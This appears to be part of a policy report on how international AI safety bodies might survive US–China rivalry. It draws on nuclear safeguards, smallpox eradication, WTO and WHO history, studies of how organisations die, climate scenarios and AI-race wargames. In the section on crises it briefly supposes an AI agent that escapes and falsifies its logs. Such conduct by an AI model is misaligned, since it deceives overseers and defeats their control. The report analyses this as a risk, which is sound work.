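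Chinese officials agree that there should be one system but object to who runs the current one. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development of AI, which Chinese diplomats often call "small cliques". At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation, not one country's solo effort, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. He also warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* interprets as a rebuke to American policy. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying at the same event that a handful of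 countries or companies cannot govern the technology.

Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to measure the difference between the two models. They scored 15 AI governance bodies and texts on how strongly each emphasises certain principles, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

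Guey and colleagues also rated how open each body is, from 0 for a club to 1 for universal membership. The Network scored −1 for orientation and 0.25 for openness. The UN panel and Dialogue both scored 0 for orientation and 1 for openness, and WAICO scored +2 and 1. The only other case that combined universal membership with a clear emphasis on sovereignty and development was China's own 2023 initiative. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO fills an empty position, and they regard it as competitive regime creation in Morse and Keohane's sense.

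The formula exaggerates the contrast because it has three terms on one side and two on the other. A text that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1 instead of 0, and WAICO could have scored +2 even with the maximum score for safety. The coding dates from June 2026, before the signing, and relies on what China said WAICO would be. Membership is open to any state, as promised, but the Council has to approve each application.

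The Chinese complaint about representation is nevertheless hard to dismiss. Only the Network's ten members have a say in its methods, although people everywhere use the models it tests. China has been less convincing about the remedy. A wide membership gives an organisation legitimacy but makes members more reluctant to share a dangerous test result, because 37 other governments would see it. WAICO's members would benefit most from early access to Chinese models, which the Network's institutes have no known way of getting. China could ask its developers to provide this access, but the founding agreement does not oblige the developers to do so.

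## How other international bodies fared under rivalry

WAICO does not yet legally exist and the Network is two years old, so evidence of how such bodies hold up over decades has to come from older organisations. Useful questions about each are how hostile its main states were to each other, which part of its capacity held or failed, and why. The best-known cases are a biased sample, because people remember dramatic successes and failures, but statistical studies of hundreds of organisations offer a check.

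### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors work much like auditors. A plant's operator declares how much uranium or plutonium it holds, and the inspectors weigh containers, take samples and compare the results with the plant's books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

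If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg and ends with 507 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. The International Atomic Energy Agency compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. But at a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved the material.

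The United States and the Soviet Union were nuclear rivals, yet both came to support these inspections. The Soviet Union opposed them at first but changed its position in 1963. It particularly feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, while the United States feared that each new nuclear state would make war more likely. Neither fell behind the other by stopping third countries from building bombs, so the concern about relative gains that Grieco described hardly applied.

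The inspections also revealed almost nothing about the superpowers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The United States and the Soviet Union later voluntarily opened some civilian plants to inspectors, but not their weapons programmes.

The two governments also shared intelligence about third countries. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, and several governments then put pressure on South Africa.

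The IAEA lacked or lost access in countries it was inspecting. Iraq was able to hide a nuclear weapons programme until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, partly because inspectors visited only the sites it had declared. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002. Iran suspended cooperation after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

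### Smallpox

The Soviet Union and its allies walked out of the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1949 and 1950. Soon after they returned, the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed at the 1958 World Health Assembly that WHO eradicate smallpox. Progress was slow until 1967, when WHO began an intensified programme under an American, Donald Henderson.

The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of smallpox vaccine over two decades. The United States supplied money and specialists, and its aid agency funded a campaign across 20 countries in West and Central Africa. Laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands tested vaccine from many producers against a common standard, so a country did not have to trust the producer's government. Field teams learnt to look for outbreaks and vaccinate the people around each case, which took far fewer doses than vaccinating everyone.

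In 1967 smallpox infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The programme cost about $300 million, roughly a third of it from international sources.

The smallpox eradication campaign kept every part of its capacity despite superpower rivalry. Each superpower could stop vaccinating its own population once the disease was gone, and sending vaccine abroad gave away no military advantage. Results were also easy to check, because smallpox leaves visible scars and has no animal host in which it could persist undetected.

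Cooperation to eradicate smallpox did not stop the Soviet Union from developing the virus as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later described how the programme produced it in large quantities. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous because fewer people were immune. Rivals can therefore cooperate in good faith against a disease while one of them prepares to use it in war.

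### The court that lost its judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles disputes in two stages. A panel rules on a complaint, and either side may then appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven judges when full and needs three to hear a case. WTO member governments appoint the judges by consensus, so any one government can block an appointment.

In the 2010s, the United States began blocking the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, arguing that the judges had exceeded their powers and missed deadlines. Some of the disputed rulings concerned Chinese state-owned companies, but the United States also objected to rulings in cases brought by allies. On 11 December 2019, the number of judges fell to one, and the Appellate Body could no longer take new cases. About 130 governments have since asked more than 80 times to begin filling the seats, and the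 United States has refused each time.

No government abolished the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body or rewrote its mandate, but it has no judges. Dispute panels still issue rulings, but a government that loses can disregard the ruling by filing an appeal that no one can hear. The dispute then stays unresolved, and the ruling does not become binding.

In 2020 the EU, China, Canada and others agreed to send appeals in trade disputes among themselves to arbitrators instead of the WTO's appeal judges. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025. The EU and China have used the arrangement against each other in a patent dispute that ended with an award in 2025. This gives some support to Snidal's argument that a small group can take over from a leader, even though this group contains rivals. The group could replace the judges, but it cannot bind the United States, which has not joined.

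### The World Health Organization without the United States

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. US relations with the other members were far less hostile than during the Cold War, but the country had been WHO's largest government donor, giving about $1.3 billion in 2022–23.

In May 2025 the remaining members approved a $4.2 billion budget for 2026–27, 21% below the $5.3 billion WHO had first proposed. They raised their compulsory contributions by 20%, but this covered only part of the loss. In November 2025 WHO expected to have 2,371 fewer posts by June 2026, down about a quarter from 9,401 at the start of 2025.

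Information sharing declined unevenly. In January 2025, the American government told staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to stop working with WHO. A month later, American scientists still joined by video when WHO chose the virus strains for the next influenza vaccine. American manufacturers needed that decision as much as anyone, so the exception fits Keohane's view that governments preserve their access to useful information.

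The withdrawal may even have helped the negotiations on a binding pandemic treaty. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) raises the possibility that the remaining members would not have agreed on the treaty if the United States had stayed in the talks. The agreement, adopted in May 2025, left one of the hardest subjects, the sharing of dangerous pathogens and of the vaccines made from them, to an annex that governments still had to negotiate. Sharing AI test results presents a similar problem, because the most useful material is also the hardest to share.

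### The Arctic Council

The Arctic Council brings together the eight countries with Arctic territory. Its founding declaration of 1996 excludes military security in order to avoid military quarrels. The other seven members still stopped taking part in its meetings on 3 March 2022, after Russia, which was then the chair, invaded Ukraine.

The other seven members of the Arctic Council restarted projects without Russia in June 2022. Russia handed the chair to Norway in May 2023, and a few months later all eight members agreed on a way for the working groups to take decisions in writing. Online working group meetings with Russian participants resumed in early 2024. Ministers stayed away much longer, so contact among specialists recovered before contact among politicians, as Haas's theory would suggest, although political leaders had to permit the specialists to meet.

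The main loss was information. Russia has about half of the Arctic coastline and much of the world's permafrost, and many foreign scientists could no longer visit its field stations or get data from them. Satellites and computer models fill only some of the gap. The other seven Arctic countries can continue to publish reports on the Arctic, but without Russian measurements those reports may be less accurate for the Arctic as a whole than for the area outside Russia.

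### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research for 195 member governments. Unpaid scientists write its reports, and governments approve the summaries line by line. In February 2025 the US government kept its delegation away from an IPCC meeting in China, and NASA ended its support for one of the panel's technical teams. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC.

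The panel has continued work on its next assessment. Its reports rely on publicly available research, and American universities arranged to nominate scientists when their government stopped doing so. Losing American money and government specialists still matters, but the panel can replace an individual author much more easily than WHO can replace its largest donor.

One government's departure did not stop the IPCC, but disagreement among the remaining members has delayed a decision on when to publish its main reports. They failed to agree at meetings in February and October 2025, partly because some governments wanted the reports in time for a UN review of climate policy in 2028 and others did not. The IPCC decides by consensus, so a few governments were able to hold up the decision.

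| Body | Relations between the main states | What held | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Cold War enemies | Mandate, resources, some intelligence sharing | Access to states that hid material or stopped cooperating |
| Smallpox programme | Cold War enemies | All five parts | – |
| WTO Appellate Body | United States at odds with China and with allies | Mandate on paper | Uptake of rulings |
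| WHO | United States at odds with most members | Mandate, some technical exchange | Resources |
| Arctic Council | Russia at odds with the other seven | Mandate, later some expert contact | Information from Russia |
| IPCC | United States at odds with most members | Mandate, access to published research | American government support, an agreed timetable |

Hostility alone explains little of this pattern. The most hostile rivals in the table achieved the most, because both wanted the result and neither could get it alone. The United States did not want the Appellate Body's rulings in the same way, even when they came from disputes among friendly countries. But nuclear safeguards and smallpox eradication are famous because they worked, and six cases cannot show how often rivals cooperate this successfully.

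### How many organisations die

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, of which 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Counts vary with the definitions used. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) cites another dataset in which 200 of 534 had ended.

Cooperation is less fragile than these figures suggest. In nearly half of the 218 cases, another body replaced or absorbed the organisation, so some of its work continued. Large bodies also die less often than small ones, although *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 major ones that have died since 1815.

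International organisations end more often in periods of conflict. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organisations ended, compared with 5% in the 1980s. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later paper, *What Kills International Organizations?*, also finds that external shocks are a leading cause. Timing alone cannot show how a war ends an organisation, or why most organisations survive, so she compared different kinds of organisation.

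Global bodies were much less likely to shut down than regional ones in Europe, Africa and the Americas, and technical and scientific bodies were less likely to shut down than economic ones. Of the 47 organisations that existed just before the First World War, about a third shut down during it or in the following decade. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures, founded in 1875, survived and still keeps measurements comparable between countries.

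That is encouraging for a network that now has "measurement" in its name, but another technical body did not last. From 1882 a European conference set common railway standards so that wagons could cross borders, but railways also carried armies. The conference formally survived the war, but the struggle between France and Germany left it deadlocked, and it dissolved in 1938. Some AI evaluation methods also have direct military uses, so AI evaluation resembles railway standards as well as weights and measures.

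The risk of death also fell considerably after an organisation's first three decades, and those that died were 23 years old on average. The Network is young, has ten members and does not admit every state, all of which are associated with a higher risk. But it is looser than the bodies in these datasets, which have founding agreements between governments and permanent offices, so the figures are only a rough guide to what might happen to it.

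### Organisations that exist but do little

Counting only the organisations that have died misses those that still exist but have stopped being useful. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 organisations set up to promote trade among their members. She estimated how much trade to expect among each organisation's members from the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors. An active organisation counted as alive if its members traded at least that much, and as a "zombie" if they traded less. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

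The labels are open to question because a war or bad roads may keep trade between members low, whatever the organisation does. A measure based on trade would also miss bodies that find a new purpose, such as the West African group ECOWAS, which achieved little on trade but became an effective organiser of peacekeeping.

Gray argues that organisations stay vital if they can attract good staff and let them act independently. Her example of decline is CARICOM, the Caribbean trade body, which has its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana. As the city became poorer and more dangerous, CARICOM found it harder to fill senior posts. AI safety institutes compete with rich companies for the same specialists, so difficulty recruiting may be a more immediate danger to them than abolition.

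In a later policy brief, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record, and distinguishes between life, stagnation, change and decline. The Network's joint tests point to stagnation, as the last known one dates from July 2025, while its guidance on methods points to a change in what it produces. Another joint test, or a continued lack of one, would help to show which description fits better.

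### What happens when states leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recorded 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. The rate has not risen in recent decades. Governments carried out only about a tenth of their threats to leave, and about half of those that left later came back. The United States has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

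von Borzyskowski and Vabulas interpret withdrawal mainly as a way of bargaining. States were more likely to leave if their preferences had moved away from those of other members, or if they were losing power and expected to have a weaker hand later. Nationalism and populism did not consistently predict it. The American voting record at the UN fits the pattern of a member that has moved away from the others.

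One country's departure from an international body doesn't usually lead others to leave, but it sometimes does when that country is powerful. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight other countries followed within five years. Around 1950, several Soviet bloc governments also left several bodies at once.

International organisations usually survive when a member leaves. The conference paper *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation is more likely to die as the share of members leaving rises. When a regional hegemon, the strongest power in its region, leaves, the organisation tends to survive, often because it reforms and the state rejoins. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that an organisation is more likely to die when founding members leave. The United States is both a founder of the Network and its most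 powerful member, so the two findings suggest opposite outcomes if it left.

These data also miss many of the effects of rivalry, because governments can obstruct or boycott a body without withdrawing from it. The United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body without leaving the WTO, and seven governments stopped attending Arctic Council meetings without giving up their seats.

The American order of January 2026 to withdraw from 66 international bodies covers only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs. Many of the 66 are funds or coalitions, or UN offices that have no member states. A later president could rejoin, but a body that has lost its specialists would take longer to recover them than to readmit a member.

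### Whether a large staff protects a body

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested whether an organisation's design affects its chance of survival. They took a sample of 150 organisations that existed between 1815 and 2014, of which 36 died, 16 were replaced and nine merged into others. Their statistical model estimates the risk of dying in a given year among organisations that have survived until then:

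risk = baseline risk × e^(βx)

In this simplified version, x is 1 if an organisation has more than 50 staff and 0 otherwise. The full model adds similar terms for other features. For the years since 1945, Debre and Dijkstra estimated β at −2.22. Since e^−2.22 is about 0.11, a larger organisation had about an 89% lower risk of dying than an otherwise similar smaller one. The estimate's standard error is large enough that the data are also compatible with a reduction of only about 40%.

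Clauses that make a treaty flexible, such as those on amendment and withdrawal, had no clear effect on whether an organisation survived, and neither did war between its members. Diverging preferences made members more likely to replace an organisation with a new one, but no more likely to end it outright.

The result on war seems to contradict Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's finding that organisational deaths cluster in periods of conflict, but the two studies measure different things. A world war can cut an organisation's funds and stop its staff from travelling even if its members are not fighting each other. Debre and Dijkstra also studied only 36 deaths, which makes a moderate effect hard to detect.

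Debre and Dijkstra's result on staff is also weakened by missing data. They had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. Where numbers were missing, they counted an organisation as small if the historical literature gave no sign of a large staff, so some failed organisations may look small because they left poor records. Governments also give more staff to bodies they value and would keep anyway, and Debre and Dijkstra do not claim to have separated this from the protective effect of the staff.

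Only four large organisations in the sample ceased to exist. The League of Nations ended because of the Second World War, the Soviet bloc's economic council because of the end of the Cold War, and the commission that had governed the occupied Rhineland because of German rearmament. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, is the closest parallel to an AI institution. It had a large staff, but its subject, computing, changed quickly, and it faced competition from UNESCO.

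The study suggests that the Network's structure makes it vulnerable. Its members employ hundreds of people between them, but those people work for their own governments. If a government loses interest, the Network has no large staff of its own to look for other funds or propose a compromise. Even a large staff offers only limited protection, since WHO has thousands of employees and survived but still lost a quarter of its posts.

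### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In 2023 the founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, and the UN secretary-general supported the idea. The comparison fails first on measurement, because there is no agreed quantity of AI that makes a weapon, and a model's abilities depend on the tools and instructions that an evaluator gives it. The inspectors' formula also compares opening and closing stock, so it can reveal that 8 kg of plutonium has been stolen. If someone copied a model's weights, the formula would show nothing unaccounted for, because the original file would still be in place.

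Chips are easier to count, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them. But *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the cost of the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If a model needs 100 units of computing power today, a comparable one would need about one unit in four years. A limit on computing power that caught every such project now would soon miss most of them. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink like that, so nuclear inspectors have years to learn their work.

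AI also differs from nuclear material in who owns it. Governments own or closely license nearly all sensitive nuclear material, so an agreement between governments covers the people who handle it. Private companies hold the leading AI models, but international supervision may still be possible. The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, also deals with an industry of companies, and it audits governments' oversight of airlines instead of inspecting the airlines itself. The Carnegie Endowment explains that countries are expected to close their airspace to an airline that breaks the rules. A government could similarly bar an unsafe model from its market, but it cannot stop an open-weight model at the border as it can an aircraft.

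The IPCC's methods are too slow for AI. Its main reports take six to seven years and involve thousands of scientists, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within months. The International AI Safety Report has partly solved this by publishing roughly once a year with a much smaller group. But it still needs developers to tell it about unreleased models, while climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without a company's permission.

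The most serious difference is who would be inspected. Cold War nuclear safeguards worked because the superpowers were mainly watching other countries. The United States and China make most frontier models, so an inspection system that left both out would miss the most capable ones. Inspecting their leading laboratories would be more like letting Soviet inspectors into an American weapons plant, and neither superpower accepted that kind of inspection when they agreed on safeguards. Ho and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to monitor compliance adequately across major geopolitical divides, although they considered safety a possible shared interest of the major powers.

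Smallpox eradication is an even looser parallel. It had a clear end point, and the vaccine revealed nothing useful to an enemy. AI safety work has no such end point, and some of its techniques also make models more capable. Its closest equivalent to a vaccine is probably a security patch for widely used software, which protects whoever installs it but can also help an attacker find unpatched systems.

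### Lessons that survive

The motive behind nuclear safeguards applies to AI better than the method does. Washington and Beijing could both lose if a criminal group used an open-weight model to attack hospitals or banks, and stopping such a group would not favour either of them. They could share warnings about third parties, as Moscow did about South Africa, even if they are not yet willing to inspect each other. The AI incident channel could carry these warnings if its rules allow them. The smallpox case suggests that cooperating against criminals would not show that either government had given up the same methods itself.

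An international body's decision rules affect how well it withstands rivalry, whatever technology it governs. The WTO's appeals body lost its judges because a single member could veto appointments. The UN was able to create its AI panel because a majority could appoint it over American opposition. However, a state that expects to lose majority votes may leave or never join.

A body with one main funder is vulnerable even if nobody attacks its mandate. Britain funds the International AI Safety Report, so a change in British priorities could damage the report's budget as the US departure damaged WHO's. Spreading the cost among several governments would help, but only if they agree on their shares before the main funder leaves.

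Replacements work when the remaining members already have what the body needs. The EU and China could find trade arbitrators, and American universities could put forward climate scientists. But nobody could replace Russia's permafrost measurements, and foreign institutes could not replace an American model that its developer did not share abroad. Governments that want AI testing to survive a dispute would therefore gain more from securing access to models in advance than from founding another body afterwards.

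AI safety institutions would also benefit from making it easy for members to return after a political break. States often do return, and the Arctic Council's working groups resumed contact with Russia while its war in Ukraine continued. A long absence does more harm in AI, because an institute that misses a year of joint work may come back to models and test methods it has never used. Continuing to exchange methods in writing during the break would make returning easier and would not require either side to share a model.

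## Scenarios of a more divided world

Governments and companies plan for possible future divisions using scenario analysis, in which they work out what would follow from a set of stated assumptions without estimating how likely those assumptions are to come true. Critics can show that the assumptions contradict each other or that the consequences don't follow from them, but they can't refute a scenario just because it never happened.

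*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces the scenario method to strategists of the 1960s such as Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The method became popular in business after the oil company Shell came through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors. Shell's success is weak evidence for the method, because companies have less reason to publicise scenarios that didn't help them.

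### How climate researchers built a set

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five standard descriptions of how the world may develop this century, written for climate research. *The roads ahead* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2015) explains how the narratives were written. O'Neill's group began with two outcomes: how hard it would be for a society to cut its emissions, and how hard it would be to cope with a warmer climate. Four pathways cover the combinations of high and low difficulty, and the fifth lies in the middle. Many other scenario writers begin with causes, such as population growth, and ask where they lead.

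Experts then listed the features of a society that would make either task harder. These fell into six categories: population, human development, economy and lifestyle, policies and institutions, technology, and natural resources. The researchers combined the features into narratives, checked whether each narrative led to the intended combination of difficulties, and revised any that did not. They also posted drafts and received 38 pages of comments from 18 reviewers.

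The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) leave out climate policy so that researchers can add the same policy to each pathway and compare the results. If one pathway already included a carbon tax, nobody could tell whether lower emissions came from the tax or from the kind of society the pathway described. *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017) summarizes what the pathways imply for energy, land use and emissions.

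The five combinations, as summarised in the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *What are shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs)?*, are:

| Pathway | Difficulty of cutting emissions | Difficulty of coping with climate change |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Low | Low |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Medium | Medium |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | High | High |
| SSP4, inequality | Low | High |
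| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | High | Low |

### Regional rivalry and inequality

SSP3 is the pathway closest to geopolitical fragmentation. Global Data Lab's *Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)* describes a world in which nationalism revives, and worries about competitiveness and security lead to regional and global conflicts. Governments focus on national interests and give less support to international institutions. Investment in education and technology falls, and inequality persists or grows. Population grows slowly in industrialised countries but quickly in developing ones.

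These features reinforce each other. A government that wants to produce its own food and energy gives up some of the gains from trade, so it has less money for schools and research. Clean technology then improves slowly, which makes emissions harder to cut. A large, poor population with weak institutions also finds it harder to cope with floods and droughts.

In SSP4 the main division is between people, within and across countries. Some are well educated and work in advanced, internationally connected industries, while many others have little schooling and do low-paid manual work. A small political and business elite gains power, and social unrest becomes more common. Technology still advances quickly in the industries the elite controls. Well-connected governments and companies can therefore cut emissions fairly easily, but poor people have little protection from the warming that still occurs.

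In SSP3, two rich countries may refuse to work together because they are rivals. In SSP4, their experts may cooperate closely while most of the world has no part in the work. An international network may be equally small in both pathways, in SSP3 because members left and in SSP4 because it never admitted poorer countries.

### One institute in three futures

O'Neill and colleagues expected other researchers to extend the basic SSPs to particular countries or subjects, such as water or health, as long as the extensions stayed consistent with the originals. Their paper doesn't cover AI safety institutes, so the example below is an inference from the pathways and the record of existing institutes.

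The table describes the position of a hypothetical institute after about ten years in each pathway. The institute has 40 technical staff and is in a fairly rich country with no frontier developer. It belongs to the Network, depends on foreign companies for early access to models, and rents most of its computing power.

| Part of capacity | SSP1, sustainability | SSP3, regional rivalry | SSP4, inequality |
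|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Broad, because the government cares about social harms as well as security | Narrow, because the government puts national security and rivals' models first | Focused on advanced industries, because a small elite sets priorities |
| Access | Reliable, because governments agree on early testing in advance | Mostly open-weight models, because foreign governments keep closed ones at home | Good but on companies' terms, because the country belongs to the connected group |
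| Information | Crosses most borders, because governments treat AI risk as a shared problem | Stays within a bloc, because each government fears helping a rival | Moves quickly among leading institutes, because their staff and companies know each other |
| Resources | Grow steadily, because education spending rises and countries share costs | Decline, because the country trains fewer specialists and its economy grows slowly | Plentiful, because advanced industries prosper and help to pay |
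| Uptake | High, because governments trust each other's tests | High at home for warnings about rivals, low abroad, because governments distrust foreign findings | Uneven, because companies protect important customers first |

The decline in SSP3 would be hard to notice at first. Suppose that a tenth of the staff leave each year:

staff next year = 0.9 × staff this year + recruits

If the institute recruits four people a year, its staff stays at 40. If it recruits only two, it has 38 people after one year and 27 after ten. Recruitment is a better early sign of trouble than the number of staff, which falls only slightly in the first year. Rivalry might also encourage the government to give the institute a larger share of a shrinking budget, but higher salaries would not quickly produce more specialists.

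The entries in the SSP4 column depend heavily on where the institute is. In a poor country, the same institute would probably have no early access, and its best evaluators would leave for better-paid jobs abroad. It might do worse than in SSP3, where a government cut off from foreign expertise would at least have a reason to build its own.

In SSP4, even the rich country's institute could look more successful than it was. It might test many models before release and persuade developers to fix flaws that threaten banks, while nobody tests how the same models behave in the languages of poorer countries. A count of pre-deployment tests, one of the observable signs of access, would not show that this testing was missing.

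### Games about an AI race

Unlike a written scenario, in which the writer decides what everyone does, a strategy game lets players make their own decisions, so they can surprise the designer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours of play.

Four teams represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects without knowing what the others will do. It can keep its choices secret. A facilitator then decides the results, sometimes by rolling dice. Research lets teams develop more advanced systems, ending with "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys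 such a system, a final dice roll usually decides whether it is safe.

In the games, companies usually sided with their own governments, and the Chinese government and its company acted almost as a single team. Teams stole model weights and research secrets in most games. When one bloc was close to finishing, the other often attacked it. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for chips was the main reason for Chinese action against Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Losing that supply slowed AI development but did not stop it.

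In these games, no company or government chose to delay its most advanced system because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators almost always offered that choice. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and at least one team usually broke it. This can happen even when most teams are honest. If each of four teams kept its promise with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, the chance that all four did so would be 0.7⁴, or 24%. If good verification raised each team's probability to 95%, that chance would be 81%. These percentages are invented, but they fit the facilitators' view that good outcomes need years of building trust and agreements that each side can check.

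The rules explain part of these results. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, and set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Players also know when a session is about to end, which gives them a reason to cheat in the last round, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Real governments rarely know which round is the last.

The games are also poor evidence about what AI safety institutes can do, because no team represents an institute or a middle power (an influential state other than the United States or China). In early versions, the designers tried adding teams that neither did advanced AI research nor had authority over companies that did, and found that these teams rarely changed the outcome. That may be realistic, but it may also be because the game rewards power more than knowledge. For example, Britain's institute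 found flaws in an American company's model before its release, and the published rules have no obvious equivalent.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most participants came from Europe and North America, so Westerners often played Chinese leaders. However, at least 39 sessions included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance. The paper is therefore most useful as a list of plausible dangers, such as theft from an institute that holds an unreleased model.

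### Waiting for a crisis

In the games, negotiations often began only near the end, when the danger was obvious. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published in March by the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that in reality, too, rapid progress towards binding international rules may be possible only after a crisis.

Skeptics of international AI regulation see little reason for the United States to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home. They also think China cannot accept inspections that would expose model weights or training methods. International bodies can't force either country to change its position, and companies hold most of the information that a regulator would need. A crisis could change this by making inaction worse than cooperation.

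Wilkinson and colleagues describe three types of crisis, using categories from the 2025 International AI Safety Report. In a crisis of malicious use, someone might use AI to develop a pathogen, or to support a coup with fake messages from national leaders. In a malfunction, an autonomous weapon might attack the wrong target, or AI that controls a power grid might cause failures that spread. A systemic crisis might begin when several major AI providers fail at once, causing banks, hospitals and food distributors to fail too. One type of crisis can set off another, for example if a cyberattack causes panic in financial markets.

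They compare three past crises to see when governments respond well:

- The financial crisis of 2007–08 hurt all the major economies at once. Economists understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the means to act. Governments later agreed on stricter rules for banks and created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks.
- The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but few international rules followed because no body had the authority or a plan.
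- COVID-19 caused more than 7 million officially recorded deaths. Governments argued about its origin and competed for vaccines, and the pandemic produced little lasting international machinery for dealing with similar threats.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if nobody can deny the problem and the harm falls about equally on all the major powers. It also helps if people already trust the relevant experts and institutions exist that can coordinate a response. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI safety institutes to have formal crisis duties before a crisis happens, and suggest that the Network could host rapid-response teams.

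Geopolitical fragmentation makes some of these conditions harder to meet. If American and Chinese hospitals depended on the same AI provider, its failure would hurt both countries. If each country uses its own providers, a failure in one country gives the other less reason to cooperate and might even look like an advantage to it. An engineered pathogen would threaten everyone, but its origin could be as contested as that of COVID-19. An escaped AI agent that had falsified its logs would cause a similar dispute.

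The events of 2026 only partly support the argument. Alarm about Anthropic's Mythos helped restart talks between Washington and Beijing, but the United States responded to a security scare in June by cutting off foreigners, including allies. A frightened government may cooperate with others or close itself off, depending partly on whom it blames.

The argument is also hard to test, because when a crisis doesn't lead to good rules, supporters can say that one of the conditions was missing. For a fair test, they would have to judge the conditions before knowing the outcome. Three cases chosen for their differences can't show how often crises lead to cooperation. And cooperation doesn't always need a sudden shock. Smallpox had killed people for centuries before the superpowers joined the campaign to eradicate it.

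### Early signs in 2026

A government can use scenarios to decide which events to watch for. Each sign in the table would be more likely in one of the three pathways than in the other two. These links are again this report's inference and do not come from the original papers.

| Early sign | Pathway it suggests | Events of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict models or chips even for friendly countries | SSP3 | The American order on Anthropic's models in June and the chip rule in November |
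| Governments leave shared institutions | SSP3 | An American order to withdraw from 66 international bodies |
| Spending on technology and training falls | SSP3 | Britain gave AISI more money, and China offered training places |
| A few institutes get early access while most wait | SSP4 | Britain tested several unreleased models, while most Network members had no known access |
| Institutes from many countries test models together | SSP1 | Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3, but the Network as a whole published no known joint test |
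| Rivals warn each other of accidents | SSP1 | The United States and China agreed on an incident channel without published rules |

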